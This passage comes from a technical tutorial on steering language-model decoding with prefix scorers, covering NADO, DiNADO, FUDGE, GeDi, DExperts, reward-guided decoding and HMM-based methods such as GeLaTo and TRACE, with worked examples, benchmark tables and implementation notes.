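Another option is to start from part of a successful text. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) does this when training language models on hard reasoning problems, and it greatly reduced the number of problems on which every sample failed. Beginnings written by a Qwen model worked as well for training a Llama model as beginnings written by Llama itself. To train a prefix scorer this way, the developer would cut an accepted text in the middle, let the base model finish it several times and label the results. Prefixes that end at or after the cut need no correction weight, because the base model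 wrote everything after the cut. The labels are not valid for earlier prefixes, because the base model might have continued those differently.

Yang and colleagues train a copy of the base model to produce the rare event, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original. They use the copy only to generate samples. GPT-2 Small produces one token with a probability of 1.4 in 100 million, but 26% of the copy's texts contained it. Sets of three words in any order, as in CommonGen, were harder. For a set with an R of about 4 in a million, the copy needed one-eleventh of the computing time of plain sampling to estimate R to within a factor of ten, including training time. For a set with an R of 0.7%, it needed about 146 times as much. The two methods would take equal time at an R somewhere below 8 in 100,000, so plain sampling is probably faster at the success rates where most developers would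 consider steering.

A different loss can also make better use of rare accepted texts. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a prefix scorer by raising its scores on prefixes of accepted texts and lowering them on prefixes that the current steered model tends to produce. Accepted texts therefore supply half of the training signal, however rare they are in the base model's output. When none are available in advance, the method uses the current scorer to search for them and the true oracle to weight them. Yang and colleagues object that this still depends on finding some accepted texts, which is the original problem at the probabilities they study.

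### Why warm-up has no unique solution

Zhao and colleagues note that the best prefix scorer is unique only up to a constant factor. Lu and colleagues identify this ambiguity as a flaw in NADO's warm-up. In the two-token example, the correct scores are 0.1 for *a* and 0.6 for *b*, and the steered model starts with *a* 40% of the time. Halving both scores to 0.05 and 0.3 gives the same result. Warm-up evaluates the scorer only through the steered model's probabilities, so it can't distinguish the correct scores from rescaled versions of them.

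The main NADO loss avoids this ambiguity because it compares each score with the oracle's labels. But after warm-up, training with this loss starts from scores whose scale is arbitrary and may differ between prefixes, which would violate forward consistency.

DiNADO, their successor to NADO, splits the score into two parts:

R(hv) = β(h) × r(v | h)

The vector r gives the relative success probabilities of the next tokens, and its entries add up to 1. The scale β is a single number for the prefix. In the example, r is 1/7 for *a* and 6/7 for *b*, and β is 0.7. The decoder needs only r, because β multiplies every candidate equally. Warm-up therefore trains r alone, and only one r fits a given steered distribution. With this scaling, β is the sum of R over the vocabulary, which can run into the thousands. Scaling r so that its largest entry is 1 instead makes β the highest success probability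 among the next tokens, which lies between 0 and 1.

Lu and colleagues tested this change by running only the warm-up, on a GPT-2 Large that they had not fine-tuned for CommonGen. BLEU rose from 14.0 to 16.4 with the usual added layers as the scorer and from 15.1 to 17.2 with GPT-2 Base. For Flan-T5 Large, which already handled the task well, BLEU rose from 33.5 to 33.8 with a small separate model but fell from 32.9 to 31.7 with added layers. Coverage hardly changed in any comparison.

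### Why the gradient is noisy

Lu and colleagues' second diagnosis concerns the gradient, which tells the training program how to adjust the network. For an accepted text, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the estimate R_θ is −1/R_θ. If the network estimated 0.001, a success produces a gradient of −1,000, while a failure produces one of about 1. Let μ be the probability that the oracle contradicts a confident estimate, meaning that it accepts a text scored below δ or rejects one scored above 1 − δ. Lu and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient is at least

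μ/δ² − α²

where α is an upper limit on the size of the average gradient. With μ fixed, making the network ten times more confident raises the first term a hundredfold.

This describes a network that is confidently wrong. If the network correctly estimates that success is rare, μ is about as small as δ and the variance grows only as 1/δ. The bound is also on the gradient with respect to R_θ, but a classifier usually computes R_θ by applying a sigmoid to a logit. The gradient with respect to that logit is R_θ − C, whose magnitude never exceeds 1.

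Rare successes still cause trouble in that case, but by making the signal weak rather than making it explode. Suppose the true R is 0.001 and the network estimates 0.002. The average gradient is 0.001, while individual gradients have a standard deviation of 0.032. It takes about 1,000 samples, again 1/R, for the noise in the averaged gradient to shrink to the size of the signal.

Each success also affects the estimate for every prefix of its text, including prefixes with mistakes that the text later recovered from. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), which labels prefixes in the same way, stresses that the label records only whether that one continuation succeeded. This noise averages out over many successes but not over a handful.

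### DiNADO-Hard and DiNADO-Soft

Once r and β are separate, forward consistency no longer has to be encouraged with a penalty. In DiNADO-Hard, the network predicts R for the empty prefix and r for every later step, and the consistency equation determines β:

β(h) = R(h) / Σᵥ p(v | h) r(v | h)

At the start of the example, the sum is 0.8 × 1/7 + 0.2 × 6/7 = 0.286. With R = 0.2, this gives β = 0.7 and the correct scores of 0.1 and 0.6. Repeating the calculation at each token makes the estimates consistent throughout the sequence.

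The weakness is that every later estimate depends on the first one. If the network's first estimate is 0.4 instead of 0.2, β doubles to 1.4 and the score for *b* becomes 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. The same error passes to every later prefix, where the network can reduce it only by distorting r, the part that steers the text. Lu and colleagues attribute DiNADO-Hard's poor results to estimates above 1.

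DiNADO-Soft instead predicts β separately at every step and keeps NADO's consistency penalty. Its consistency loss, unlike NADO's, stayed below 0.5 throughout training. The table gives BLEU-4 and coverage on CommonGen's development set.

| Method | Added layers as scorer | GPT-2 Base as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| NADO | 30.3 / 97.1% | 30.8 / 97.6% |
| DiNADO-Hard | 28.3 / 97.5% | 28.9 / 97.7% |
| DiNADO-Soft | 29.9 / 97.8% | 31.6 / 98.6% |

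DiNADO-Hard matched NADO's coverage, but its BLEU was about two points lower with either scorer. Exact consistency therefore did not produce better text, as the error bounds seem to imply it would. The bounds assume accurate estimates, and the constraint made accurate estimates harder to learn.

DiNADO-Soft beat NADO in BLEU only with GPT-2 Base as the scorer. Even there, the comparison is slightly unfair. Its figures are identical to those that Lu and colleagues report elsewhere for 64 training samples per word set, while NADO's are those for 32. With 32 samples each, the lead shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5 BLEU points. The case for DiNADO-Soft is stronger in formal translation with GPT-2 Large, where it raised the formality score from NADO's 0.53 to 0.59, with BLEU at 21.1 against 20.8. (A third variant, DiNADO-Merge, puts the steering into the language model's own weights.)

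### Getting more from each sample

When a developer draws only a few texts per input, how often each one appears depends heavily on chance. Likelihood reweighting removes some of this randomness. The developer collects distinct texts, labels each one once, and weights each text's loss by its probability under the base model, divided by the total probability of the set. Four texts with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 get weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. The texts can come from repeated sampling or from beam search, which looks for the most probable ones. Choosing the most probable texts minimizes the KL divergence of the weighted set from the base model for a given number of texts, because this divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's total probability. Here it is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats.

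Lu and colleagues repeated their sample-size test of NADO with DiNADO-Soft, again with GPT-2 Base as the scorer. These are the BLEU-4 and coverage figures on the development set:

| Samples per word set | NADO | DiNADO-Soft | DiNADO-Soft with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 / 85.1% | 24.3 / 86.1% | 25.3 / 88.6% |
| 4 | 25.1 / 87.4% | 26.6 / 92.7% | 28.6 / 96.7% |
| 8 | 27.4 / 91.3% | 28.8 / 94.5% | 30.6 / 96.6% |
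| 32 | 30.8 / 97.6% | 30.9 / 97.1% | 31.3 / 97.9% |

With four samples, splitting the score adds 1.5 BLEU points and reweighting adds another 2.0. With eight, DiNADO-Soft with reweighting nearly equals NADO with 32, so it needs about a quarter as many calls to the oracle. With 32 samples, the three methods are close enough that the differences could be noise. The main advantage of DiNADO-Soft on this task is therefore that it needs fewer training samples.

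Reweighting with four samples also did better on the test set, with a BLEU of 29.1 compared with NADO's 23.4. However, GPT-4 wrote the test set's reference sentences because the benchmark's official server had closed, so BLEU there measures similarity to GPT-4's wording. The development figures are the better guide because they use the dataset's own references.

Reweighting can't create successes, so if none of the most probable texts is acceptable, every label is still 0. It also favours probable texts too much when the outputs are long. Random sampling already picks texts in proportion to their probability, so if every draw is different, weighting by probability counts it a second time. Two long texts whose log-probabilities differ by 10 would differ in weight by a factor of about 22,000, so only one of them would effectively count in training. Equal weights on ordinary samples are therefore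 safer for long outputs.

### Diagnosing a training run

Along with the loss, a developer should log the share of accepted samples, the consistency loss, and the coverage and BLEU of steered text on held-out inputs.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is low, but steering changes nothing | Almost all labels are 0 | State the requirement in the base model's input; then try warm-up and importance sampling |
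| A few texts dominate the weighted loss | The guided sampler has moved too far from the base model | Mix in base-model samples; use a weaker guide |
| The consistency loss rises and stays high | The scale of the scores drifts from prefix to prefix | Use DiNADO-Soft or a larger consistency penalty |
| Some estimates exceed 1 in DiNADO-Hard | The first estimate of R is too high | Switch to DiNADO-Soft |
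| Coverage stops rising below the target | There are too few different samples, or the base model is too weak | Use up to about 32 samples per input, with reweighting if texts are short; then try a better base model |
| BLEU falls over the epochs while coverage holds | The scorer is overfitting and distorting the choice among accepted texts | Stop earlier; add or strengthen the consistency penalty |

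## Other ways to obtain the prefix scorer

NADO needs an oracle that can label tens of thousands of samples, and a new training run for each kind of attribute. Developers can often estimate the success probability R from other resources instead, such as a corpus of formal and informal sentences or a reward model trained on human preferences. They can also fit a much simpler statistical model to the base model and compute R exactly for that model.

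### A classifier trained on labelled text

FUDGE starts from finished texts with labels such as "formal" and "informal". As in NADO, every prefix gets the label of the whole text, and Yang and Klein train a classifier to predict that label. The decoder then applies Bayes' rule:

p(v | h, attribute) ∝ p(v | h) · P(attribute | hv)

The classifier's output, P(attribute | hv), takes the place of R(hv).

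Meng and colleagues objected that people and the base model finish a prefix differently, but this concerns the data more than the method. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* proves that, under some regularity conditions, the same training on the base model's own samples converges to a stationary point of the error against the true values.

Outside text has an advantage when the attribute is rare, because half the corpus can be formal even if the base model writes only one formal sentence in a thousand. However, this balance distorts the classifier's probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives 0.5 after one token and 0.9 after another. If formal texts make up 0.1% of the base model's output instead of 50%, with all else equal, the correct values are about 0.001 and 0.009. The decoder should favor the second token by a factor of about 9, but it uses a factor of 1.8 and steers much too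 weakly. Using the classifier's odds, 1 and 9, fixes most of this.

FUDGE's classifier has to run once for every candidate token, so the decoder scores only the 200 most probable ones. No other token can appear, even if the attribute requires it, so FUDGE cannot guarantee that its output will have the attribute. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* reports that only 47% of FUDGE's sentences on CommonGen met the word constraint.

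If several attributes are independent given the text so far, the decoder can add the logarithms of their classifiers' outputs. For the Shakespeare couplets, Yang and Klein trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. Their training texts contained essentially no correct couplets, but each property was common enough to learn. For example, if each occurred independently in 10% of texts, all three would occur together in only 0.1%. Splitting a rare attribute into more common parts, where possible, is therefore another way to deal with rarity.

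FUDGE's topic experiment shows why a scorer has to look ahead. The experiment used a list of words to represent a topic such as politics, and a classifier trained to predict whether a given word would appear later in the text. The baseline was a simpler decoder that added a fixed bonus to the logits of the listed words. The evaluation counted how many different related words outside the list appeared in each text. The unsteered GPT-2 Medium averaged 0.22, the bonus method 0.14 and FUDGE 0.59. The bonus method often repeated the listed words, and human raters gave it 2.5 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.2 for FUDGE.

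For formal translation, Yang and Klein also tried translating first and then rewriting the result with a separate formality model. The rewritten translations scored 0.96 for formality but only 7.9 BLEU, less than half the unsteered model's score, because the rewriting lost much of the meaning.

Researchers still use the method. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, had GPT-4o-mini turn neutral Reuters headlines into clickbait. They trained a BERT clickbait classifier on all prefixes of the headlines, giving short ones less weight because style is hard to judge from a word or two. A second classifier recognises devices such as withholding a key fact. The decoder rewards the chosen devices and penalises clickbait.

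Aperstein and colleagues' formula departs from Bayes' rule because it subtracts the clickbait probability from the token's log-probability. With their weight of 1, a token that makes clickbait certain has its probability reduced only by a factor of 2.7 relative to a token that rules clickbait out, whereas Bayes' rule would exclude it. Some of their examples suggest that the penalty is weak. For instance, one headline generated with the penalty begins "Behind Closed Doors" and reads more like clickbait than the version generated without it. They give no success rate for the steering. Their classifier separated the two kinds of headline almost perfectly, but Reuters journalists wrote one kind and a language model wrote the other, so it may partly have learned to recognise machine-written text.

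### Two small language models in place of a classifier

GeDi obtains a classifier from a language model. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on labelled texts with the label placed at the start, so that the same network can predict the next token of a formal or an informal text. Let P₊(h) and P₋(h) be the probabilities that it gives to a prefix under the two labels. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

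P(formal | h) = P₊(h) / ( P₊(h) + P₋(h) )

A language model produces probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once, so two runs per step are enough to score every candidate. Comparing the runs also cancels whatever the two classes have in common. This is why the film-review model mentioned earlier could guide GPT-2 without changing the subject. It gives words such as "cinematic" similar probabilities under both labels, so the ratio hardly changes.

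GeDi looks ahead in a limited sense. P₊(h) is the total probability of all formal texts that start with h, so the formula gives the share of labelled texts starting with h that are formal. FUDGE's classifier estimates the same quantity from labelled text, and the same objection applies.

Krause and colleagues change the formula in ways that make it less exact. They raise P₊(h) and P₋(h) to the power α/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and α is a learned scale, because this worked better for texts of varying length. They also raise the resulting probability to a power greater than 1 to strengthen the steering. They add a classification loss to the usual language-modelling loss, which improves the network's classification accuracy but raises perplexity. This loss covers only finished texts, although the decoder applies the classifier to unfinished ones.

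DExperts uses two separate small models, an expert fine-tuned on text with the attribute and an anti-expert fine-tuned on text without it. Liu and colleagues combine their logits with the base model's as follows:

z + α (z⁺ − z⁻)

The decoder first discards tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, so the two small models reweight only plausible candidates. It then multiplies each remaining token's probability by (P₊(v | h) / P₋(v | h))^α, where P₊ and P₋ are the small models' distributions and α is the steering strength.

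The two rules differ most when success already looks certain. Suppose that, after a given prefix, one token is twice as common in formal text as in informal text, and another is half as common. With α = 1, DExperts favours the first token by an extra factor of 4, however likely the prefix is to be formal. Under GeDi's basic formula, the factor is 3.9 if the prefix has a 1% chance of being formal, 2 at 50% and 1.02 at 99%. GeDi therefore almost stops steering when success looks certain, as a decoder with the exact R would. DExperts keeps steering, which is safer if the small models are overconfident but changes the text more than necessary if they are right.

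DExperts also leaves out part of the look-ahead. Over a whole text y, its factors multiply to (P₊(y)/P₋(y))^α. To sample exactly from the base model's distribution reweighted by this product, the decoder would also need, for each candidate token, the average product of the remaining factors over the base model's continuations. With α = 1, that average is 1 if the base model continues texts as the anti-expert does, because P₊/P₋ averages to 1 over texts drawn from P₋. It therefore makes sense to choose an anti-expert that resembles the base model, such as a smaller model from the same family, and to fine-tune a copy of it as the expert.

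In the toxicity test described earlier, Liu and colleagues set α to 2 and got these results:

| System | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| Anti-expert only, with the base model as expert | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, two GPT-2 Large models | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| DExperts, two GPT-2 Small models | 11.8% | 38.2 |

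Generating directly from the non-toxic expert hardly helped, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the two models. The small pair controlled toxicity as well as the large pair did, but its perplexity was somewhat higher.

The method also needs little data. The full training set had about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments, but about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics card were enough to match GeDi. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues used about 4,000 film reviews per class. On prompts that always led the unsteered model to a negative continuation, 36% of the steered continuations were positive.

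A small expert can mislead the decoder when the text differs from its training data. *CoGate* studies this problem in code generation, where a small model trained on secure code proposes tokens to a larger one. An earlier system, CoSec+, accepts a proposal if the base model's probability for it, divided by the expert's, exceeds 0.3. This rule favours proposals to which the expert assigns low probability. Suppose the base model gives a proposed token a probability of 0.02. If the expert gives it 0.5, the ratio is 0.04 and the decoder rejects it. If the expert gives it only 0.01, the ratio is 2 and the decoder accepts it.

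CoGate uses the expert only when the expert's confidence exceeds a threshold. With StarCoder-7B, this raised the share of tasks with a working and secure program within ten attempts from 32.8% to 35.2%. DExperts is probably less vulnerable to an unsure expert, because its expert and anti-expert tend to have similar logits when both are unsure, and these cancel. But it doesn't check their confidence either.

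### Scorers learned from rewards

When a reward model grades finished texts, a prefix scorer can learn to predict the grade. The target in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* is the average reward that the base model earns from a prefix:

V(h) = E_p[ r(y) | h ]

The decoder adds a multiple of V(hv) to each candidate's logit. The average reward is easier to learn than the soft value, although it isn't the exact weight for the KL-regularised target.

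The paper compares two ways of training the scorer. The first samples texts from the base model and fits V to the final reward at every prefix, as in FUDGE. The second, called CD-Q, uses the final reward only at the end of the text. For every earlier prefix, it fits V(h) to the average of the network's own estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The training target therefore comes from forward consistency, which NADO only encourages with a penalty. In the two-token example, the target for the empty prefix is 0.20 once the estimates after "Hey" and "Good" are right. With final labels, the target would be 0 four times out of five and 1 otherwise, so CD-Q gives a less noisy signal. Its training texts also don't have to come from the base model, because the average already accounts for that model's probabilities. However, errors in later estimates spread to earlier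 ones.

How well this works depends on how predictable the reward is. When the researchers rewarded long replies, both scorers balanced reward and divergence better than the tested fine-tuning methods. When they rewarded helpful and harmless replies, token-by-token steering brought little improvement. To see how much the scorers had learned, the researchers had them choose the better of two finished replies. The scorers agreed with human preferences 63% of the time on the test set, compared with 71% for the reward model and 50% for guessing.

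Choosing among blocks of several tokens worked better than steering token by token. On the length task, choosing the best of 6 continuations for each block worked about as well as choosing the best of 50 complete replies. On helpfulness, choosing among blocks also beat token-by-token steering but did worse than choosing among complete replies, and shorter blocks generally did worse than longer ones. This suggests that the scorer could tell apart longer passages but not single tokens. The scorer transferred to two other PaLM 2 models without retraining.

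Some methods skip this training and apply an existing reward model to unfinished texts. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the general form of token-level reward guidance, a family that includes reward-augmented decoding:

q(v | h) ∝ p(v | h) exp( w r(hv) )

where w is the steering strength. This is correct only if r(hv) reflects how the text is likely to end. A reward model trained only on finished replies has learned nothing about fragments. It might give every half-written sentence a low score for being incomplete, or prefer a promising opening to one that leads to a better answer. Chittepu and colleagues note that token-level methods don't match the exact next-token probabilities.

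Autoregressive reward models, such as GenARM, avoid scoring fragments as if they were complete. They write the reward of a text as a sum with one term per token, where each term is the log-probability that a small language model g gives to the token:

r(y) = Σₜ ln g(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Training on pairs of better and worse replies adjusts these sums, and the decoder can then score every candidate in one run. The resulting rule matches DExperts with an expert and no anti-expert, so it also leaves out the base model's average over the remaining terms. Preference pairs also give little information about which tokens made a reply better, since two sets of terms with the same totals fit the pairs equally well but steer the decoder differently.

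Recent results for reward guidance are mixed. Chittepu and colleagues score text with r − λc, where r is a reward for helpfulness and c is a cost for harm. A higher λ lowers the average cost, so a quick search on a small set of prompts finds the value that meets a given limit. Of the decoding methods they test with this score, best-of-N does best and comes close to fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues and Liu, Li and colleagues report more encouraging results for guidance during generation, using the 2025 methods described earlier, which collect new texts during training. Even so, best-of-N with the same reward model is the baseline to try before training a separate prefix scorer.

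### Computing R exactly in a hidden Markov model

All the scorers so far are neural networks that guess how a text will end. With a simple enough language model, a program can calculate the answer. A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates text by moving through a sequence of hidden states. At each position it picks a state with a probability that depends only on the previous state, called a transition probability. It then picks a token with a probability that depends only on the current state, called an emission probability. The probability of tokens x₁ … xₙ together with states z₁ … zₙ is

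P(z₁) P(x₁ | z₁) · P(z₂ | z₁) P(x₂ | z₂) · … · P(zₙ | zₙ₋₁) P(xₙ | zₙ)

The states have no prescribed meaning, and their roles are learned in training. The prefix affects the future only through the current state, so the calculation of R splits into two passes. A forward pass finds how likely each state is given the prefix, and a backward pass finds the chance of success from each state.

A model with two states and three tokens is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose every text is three tokens long, must contain "please", and is equally likely to start in either state.

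| State | Stays in the same state | "please" | "Good" | "Hey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Casual | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

It is easier to calculate the chance that the word stays missing. Let mₖ(z) be the probability that the next k tokens don't include "please" if the current state is z. With no tokens left, m₀ is 1. For each additional token, working backwards,

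mₖ(z) = Σ P(z′ | z) · P(not "please" | z′) · mₖ₋₁(z′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states z′. With one token left, this gives

- formal: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64
- casual: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.96

and with two tokens left

- formal: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.96 = 0.44
- casual: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 1 × 0.96 = 0.90

The chance that "please" appears in the next two tokens is therefore 0.56 from the formal state and 0.10 from the casual one.

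The forward pass gives the state after the first token. "Hey" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 with the formal state and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 with the casual one, so after "Hey" the state is formal with probability 0.11. After "Good" it is formal with probability 0.71. Averaging over the two states gives

R("Hey") = 0.11 × 0.56 + 0.89 × 0.10 = 0.15

R("Good") = 0.71 × 0.56 + 0.29 × 0.10 = 0.43

If the base model gives "Hey" a probability of 0.8 and "Good" 0.2, multiplying by R and rescaling changes these to 0.58 and 0.42. The values of mₖ don't depend on the prefix, so the decoder can compute them once and reuse them for every text.

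### Required words with GeLaTo

*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* presents GeLaTo, which applies this method to GPT-2 Large. The researchers fitted an HMM with 4,096 states to samples from the base model, drawing 200,000 new texts in each of 40 rounds. They did not specify any required words during fitting, so the same HMM can be reused for a new set of words without further training, whereas NADO and FUDGE need a new scorer for each type of constraint.

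When several words are required, the backward pass must also track which ones are still missing. Each added word doubles the number of possible combinations, and with it the computation. Five words have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The constraint can also allow inflected forms, such as "catch" or "caught", and words made up of several tokens.

Unlike a neural scorer, the HMM can give an R of exactly 0. If one position is left and "please" is still missing, every other token has R = 0, so the decoder can't choose it. This is why every GeLaTo sentence contains all its required words. The guarantee applies within the maximum length, which was 32 tokens in the CommonGen experiments. It also requires the necessary token to be available from the base model. A decoder that keeps only the most probable tokens could drop that token and leave only candidates with R = 0.

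The table gives BLEU-4 and coverage on the CommonGen development set.

| Base model | NADO | GeLaTo |
|---|---|---|
| Does not see the required words | 26.2 / 96.1% | 30.3 / 100% |
| Sees the required words | 30.8 / 97.1% | 34.0 / 100% |

Only the first row tests the rule p × R. When the base model has the words in its input, it already tries to include them. Multiplying by an R from an HMM that ignores this would count the requirement twice. GeLaTo then uses a weighted geometric mean instead:

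q(v | h) ∝ P_HMM(v | h, words)^0.3 · p(v | h)^0.7

The best-known score, 34.0, therefore comes from a heuristic blend of two models, although BLEU stayed high for HMM weights from 0.1 to 0.8. GeLaTo also used beam search with up to 128 candidate sentences, and its BLEU rose with the number of candidates, so some of its lead over NADO may come from the search. Human raters scored GeLaTo slightly higher than NADO overall (2.60 vs. 2.54 on a three-point scale), but rated NADO slightly higher on plausibility and language quality.

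### Style and other attributes with TRACE

Formality and toxicity aren't lists of words, and an HMM can't compute R for an arbitrary neural classifier. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, make the calculation possible by simplifying the classifier. Each token x in the vocabulary has a weight w(x) between 0 and 1, and the probability that a text has the attribute is the product of its tokens' weights:

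P(attribute | y) = w(y₁) · w(y₂) · … · w(yₙ)

The backward pass is the same as before, except that the average weight of the tokens from each state replaces the probability of not emitting "please". (Banning "please" is the special case where its weight is 0 and every other weight is 1.)

Suppose "Hey" has a weight of 0.2 and the other two tokens have a weight of 1. The average weight is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92 in the formal state and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 in the casual one. Two backward steps give expected products of 0.73 (formal) and 0.21 (casual) for the next two tokens. The expected product after "Hey" is 0.27, and multiplying it by the weight of "Hey" gives a score of 0.05. "Good" scores 0.58. Steering lowers the probability of "Hey" from 0.8 to 0.27. Using only the current token's weight would lower it to 0.44, so the rest of the reduction comes from looking ahead.

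Weng and colleagues set the weights by scoring example texts with an existing classifier and fitting the sum of the log-weights to the logarithm of the score. They define the attribute as the absence of something rare, such as toxicity, so that the rare texts score near 0, where errors in the logarithm are largest. Predicting 0.5 for a text that the classifier scores at 0.1 gives a squared error of 2.6, compared with 0.35 for a text it scores at 0.9. Fitting takes seconds because the HMM stays the same. To require two attributes, the decoder multiplies their weights token by token.

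A product of token weights ignores word order, so it gives "not rude but honest" and "not honest but rude" the same score. Weng and colleagues found that it predicted toxicity clearly less well than a neural classifier, yet in their tests TRACE reduced toxicity more than GeDi or FUDGE. Accounting for how the text is likely to continue apparently made up for the weaker classifier.

The limits are clearer when the attribute is a personality. TRACE fitted weights for 76 characters from about 300 question-and-answer pairs each. According to a classifier, it imitated most characters better than a prompt instruction did. But the weights for Thor captured the vocabulary associated with him and not his voice. When the model had to define freedom in his style, it wrote about Loki and Odin instead of speaking as Thor.

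### How well the HMM matches the base model

R is exact for the HMM, but the decoder needs R for the base model, so the approximation error now comes from differences between the two models. In the worked example, the chance of success before the first token is 0.42 under the HMM. Averaging the HMM's values for "Hey" and "Good", weighted by the base model's probabilities, gives 0.20. The HMM's values satisfy forward consistency under its own next-token probabilities but not under the base model's, so errors can accumulate over a long text, as they can with an inconsistent neural scorer.

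An HMM that fits the base model better leads to better text. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* steered GPT-2 with HMMs saved at different stages of training, and BLEU rose as the HMM gave higher probability to the base model's samples. Weng and colleagues got better control of Gemma-2B when they trained the HMM on 10 million samples instead of 1 million.

However, more data can't remove the bottleneck between the prefix and the future text. The HMM passes on information about the prefix only through its hidden state, and with 4,096 states that is at most 12 bits. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* illustrates the problem with a sentence about firing someone "after just one". If the person is a coach, "season" should be a likely next word, but the HMM's predictions were almost the same for a coach and an employee.

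The paper's remedy, from late 2025, is a neural HMM. A small added layer converts the base model's detailed internal representation of the prefix into probabilities for the HMM's current state. The HMM then looks ahead as before. Its transition and emission probabilities stay fixed, so the decoder can still reuse the backward pass. To avoid running the base model on every candidate token, the decoder runs it once on the prefix and updates the state probabilities for each candidate with one ordinary HMM step.

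This lowered the HMM's perplexity by 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token alone. On CommonGen, BLEU rose from 29.0 with a standard HMM to 32.1, and both versions met every word constraint. The 12-bit limit still applies, but the neural network makes better use of those bits.

The change matters especially for translation. An ordinary HMM fitted to a translator's English output predicts the rest of the output from the English prefix alone, without the Spanish sentence. A neural HMM could get information about the Spanish sentence from the translator's internal state. The paper doesn't test translation, but it shows something similar for image captions, where the state probabilities depend on the picture.

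| Method | Data needed | Work for a new attribute | Suitable attributes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADO | Base-model samples that an oracle has labelled | Sample, label and train a network | Anything an oracle can judge, if success isn't too rare | None |
| FUDGE | Labelled texts, ideally from the base model | Train a prefix classifier | Style, topic and attributes with separable parts | None |
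| GeDi | Labelled texts of both classes | Fine-tune one small language model | Sentiment, topic, toxicity | None |
| DExperts | Texts of both classes, sometimes only hundreds | Fine-tune two small language models | Sentiment, toxicity | None |
| Controlled decoding | Prompts, sampled texts and a reward model | Train a network to predict the reward | Graded qualities that show early in a text | None |
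| Autoregressive reward model | Pairs of better and worse replies | Train a small language model | Human preferences | None |
| HMM with GeLaTo | Millions of base-model samples, once | None | Required words and phrases | All words present within the maximum length |
| HMM with TRACE | Millions of base-model samples, once, and some scored texts | Fit one weight per token | Attributes that show in individual words | Only for banned tokens (weight 0) |

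## Running the decoder

Whichever prefix scorer a developer chooses, the decoder combines it with the base model in nearly the same loop. For each new token, the decoder

1. runs the base model and converts its logits into log-probabilities, ln p(v | h);
2. runs the auxiliary model on the same prefix to get a score for each candidate token, such as ln R(hv);
3. multiplies the scores by the steering strength γ and adds them to the log-probabilities;
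4. renormalises the results with a softmax, so that the probabilities sum to 1;
5. truncates the list to the top-k or top-p tokens and renormalises again;
6. samples a token;
7. appends it to the prefix, updates both models' caches, and stops if the text is complete.

A cache stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each step processes only one new token. For a hidden Markov model, the cache is just the list of current state probabilities, which contains 4,096 numbers in TRACE.

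Working with logarithms avoids rounding small products to zero. In 16-bit arithmetic the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a probability of 10⁻⁵ multiplied by an R of 10⁻³ would round to zero. The logarithm of a score of exactly 0 is minus infinity, which the softmax handles correctly unless every candidate scores 0. In that case the decoder has to back up or start again.

### A shared tokeniser

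Besides the base model's next-token probabilities, step 3 needs two scores for the same token, so both models must split text the same way. If one model treats "formally" as one token and the other as "formal" plus "ly", there are no matching scores to add. Models from one family usually share a tokeniser, and *CoGate* uses the smallest model of each family as its expert. A classifier can avoid the problem by reading each candidate continuation as plain text, but it must then run once per candidate.

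In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) tried to stop large models from reproducing copyrighted books by mixing their probabilities with those of a small model trained only on openly licensed text. Mixing token probabilities requires a shared tokeniser, but the existing model of that kind, Comma 7B, has its own, so they trained a new 1.8-billion-parameter model with Llama 3.1's tokeniser. They also built a version of the decoder that predicts one byte at a time, by adding up the probabilities of all tokens consistent with each possible next byte. This version works across tokenisers, but it needs about four times as many steps because an English token is about four bytes long.

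### Truncating before or after reweighting

The order of steps 3 and 5 can determine whether steering has any effect. In the two-token example, if the decoder first applies top-p with a threshold of 0.8, it keeps only *a*, and no score can restore *b*. If it reweights first, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and it keeps both tokens.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless truncate first in DExperts, because a small error in the auxiliary models can have a large effect among the tens of thousands of implausible tokens. With α = 2, if the expert gives a tail token 1,000 times the probability the anti-expert does, the decoder multiplies the token's weight by a million.

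Truncating first with a generous threshold is safer for style constraints, which many different words can satisfy. When the constraint requires specific words, the decoder should reweight first or always keep the tokens that make up those words.

The effect of temperature also depends on where it is applied. Applying T = 0.5 to the combined scores changes 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.31 and 0.69. Applying it only to the base model's logits gives 0.73 and 0.27, because it strengthens that model's preference for *a* and leaves R unchanged. A low temperature on the base model alone therefore weakens the steering.

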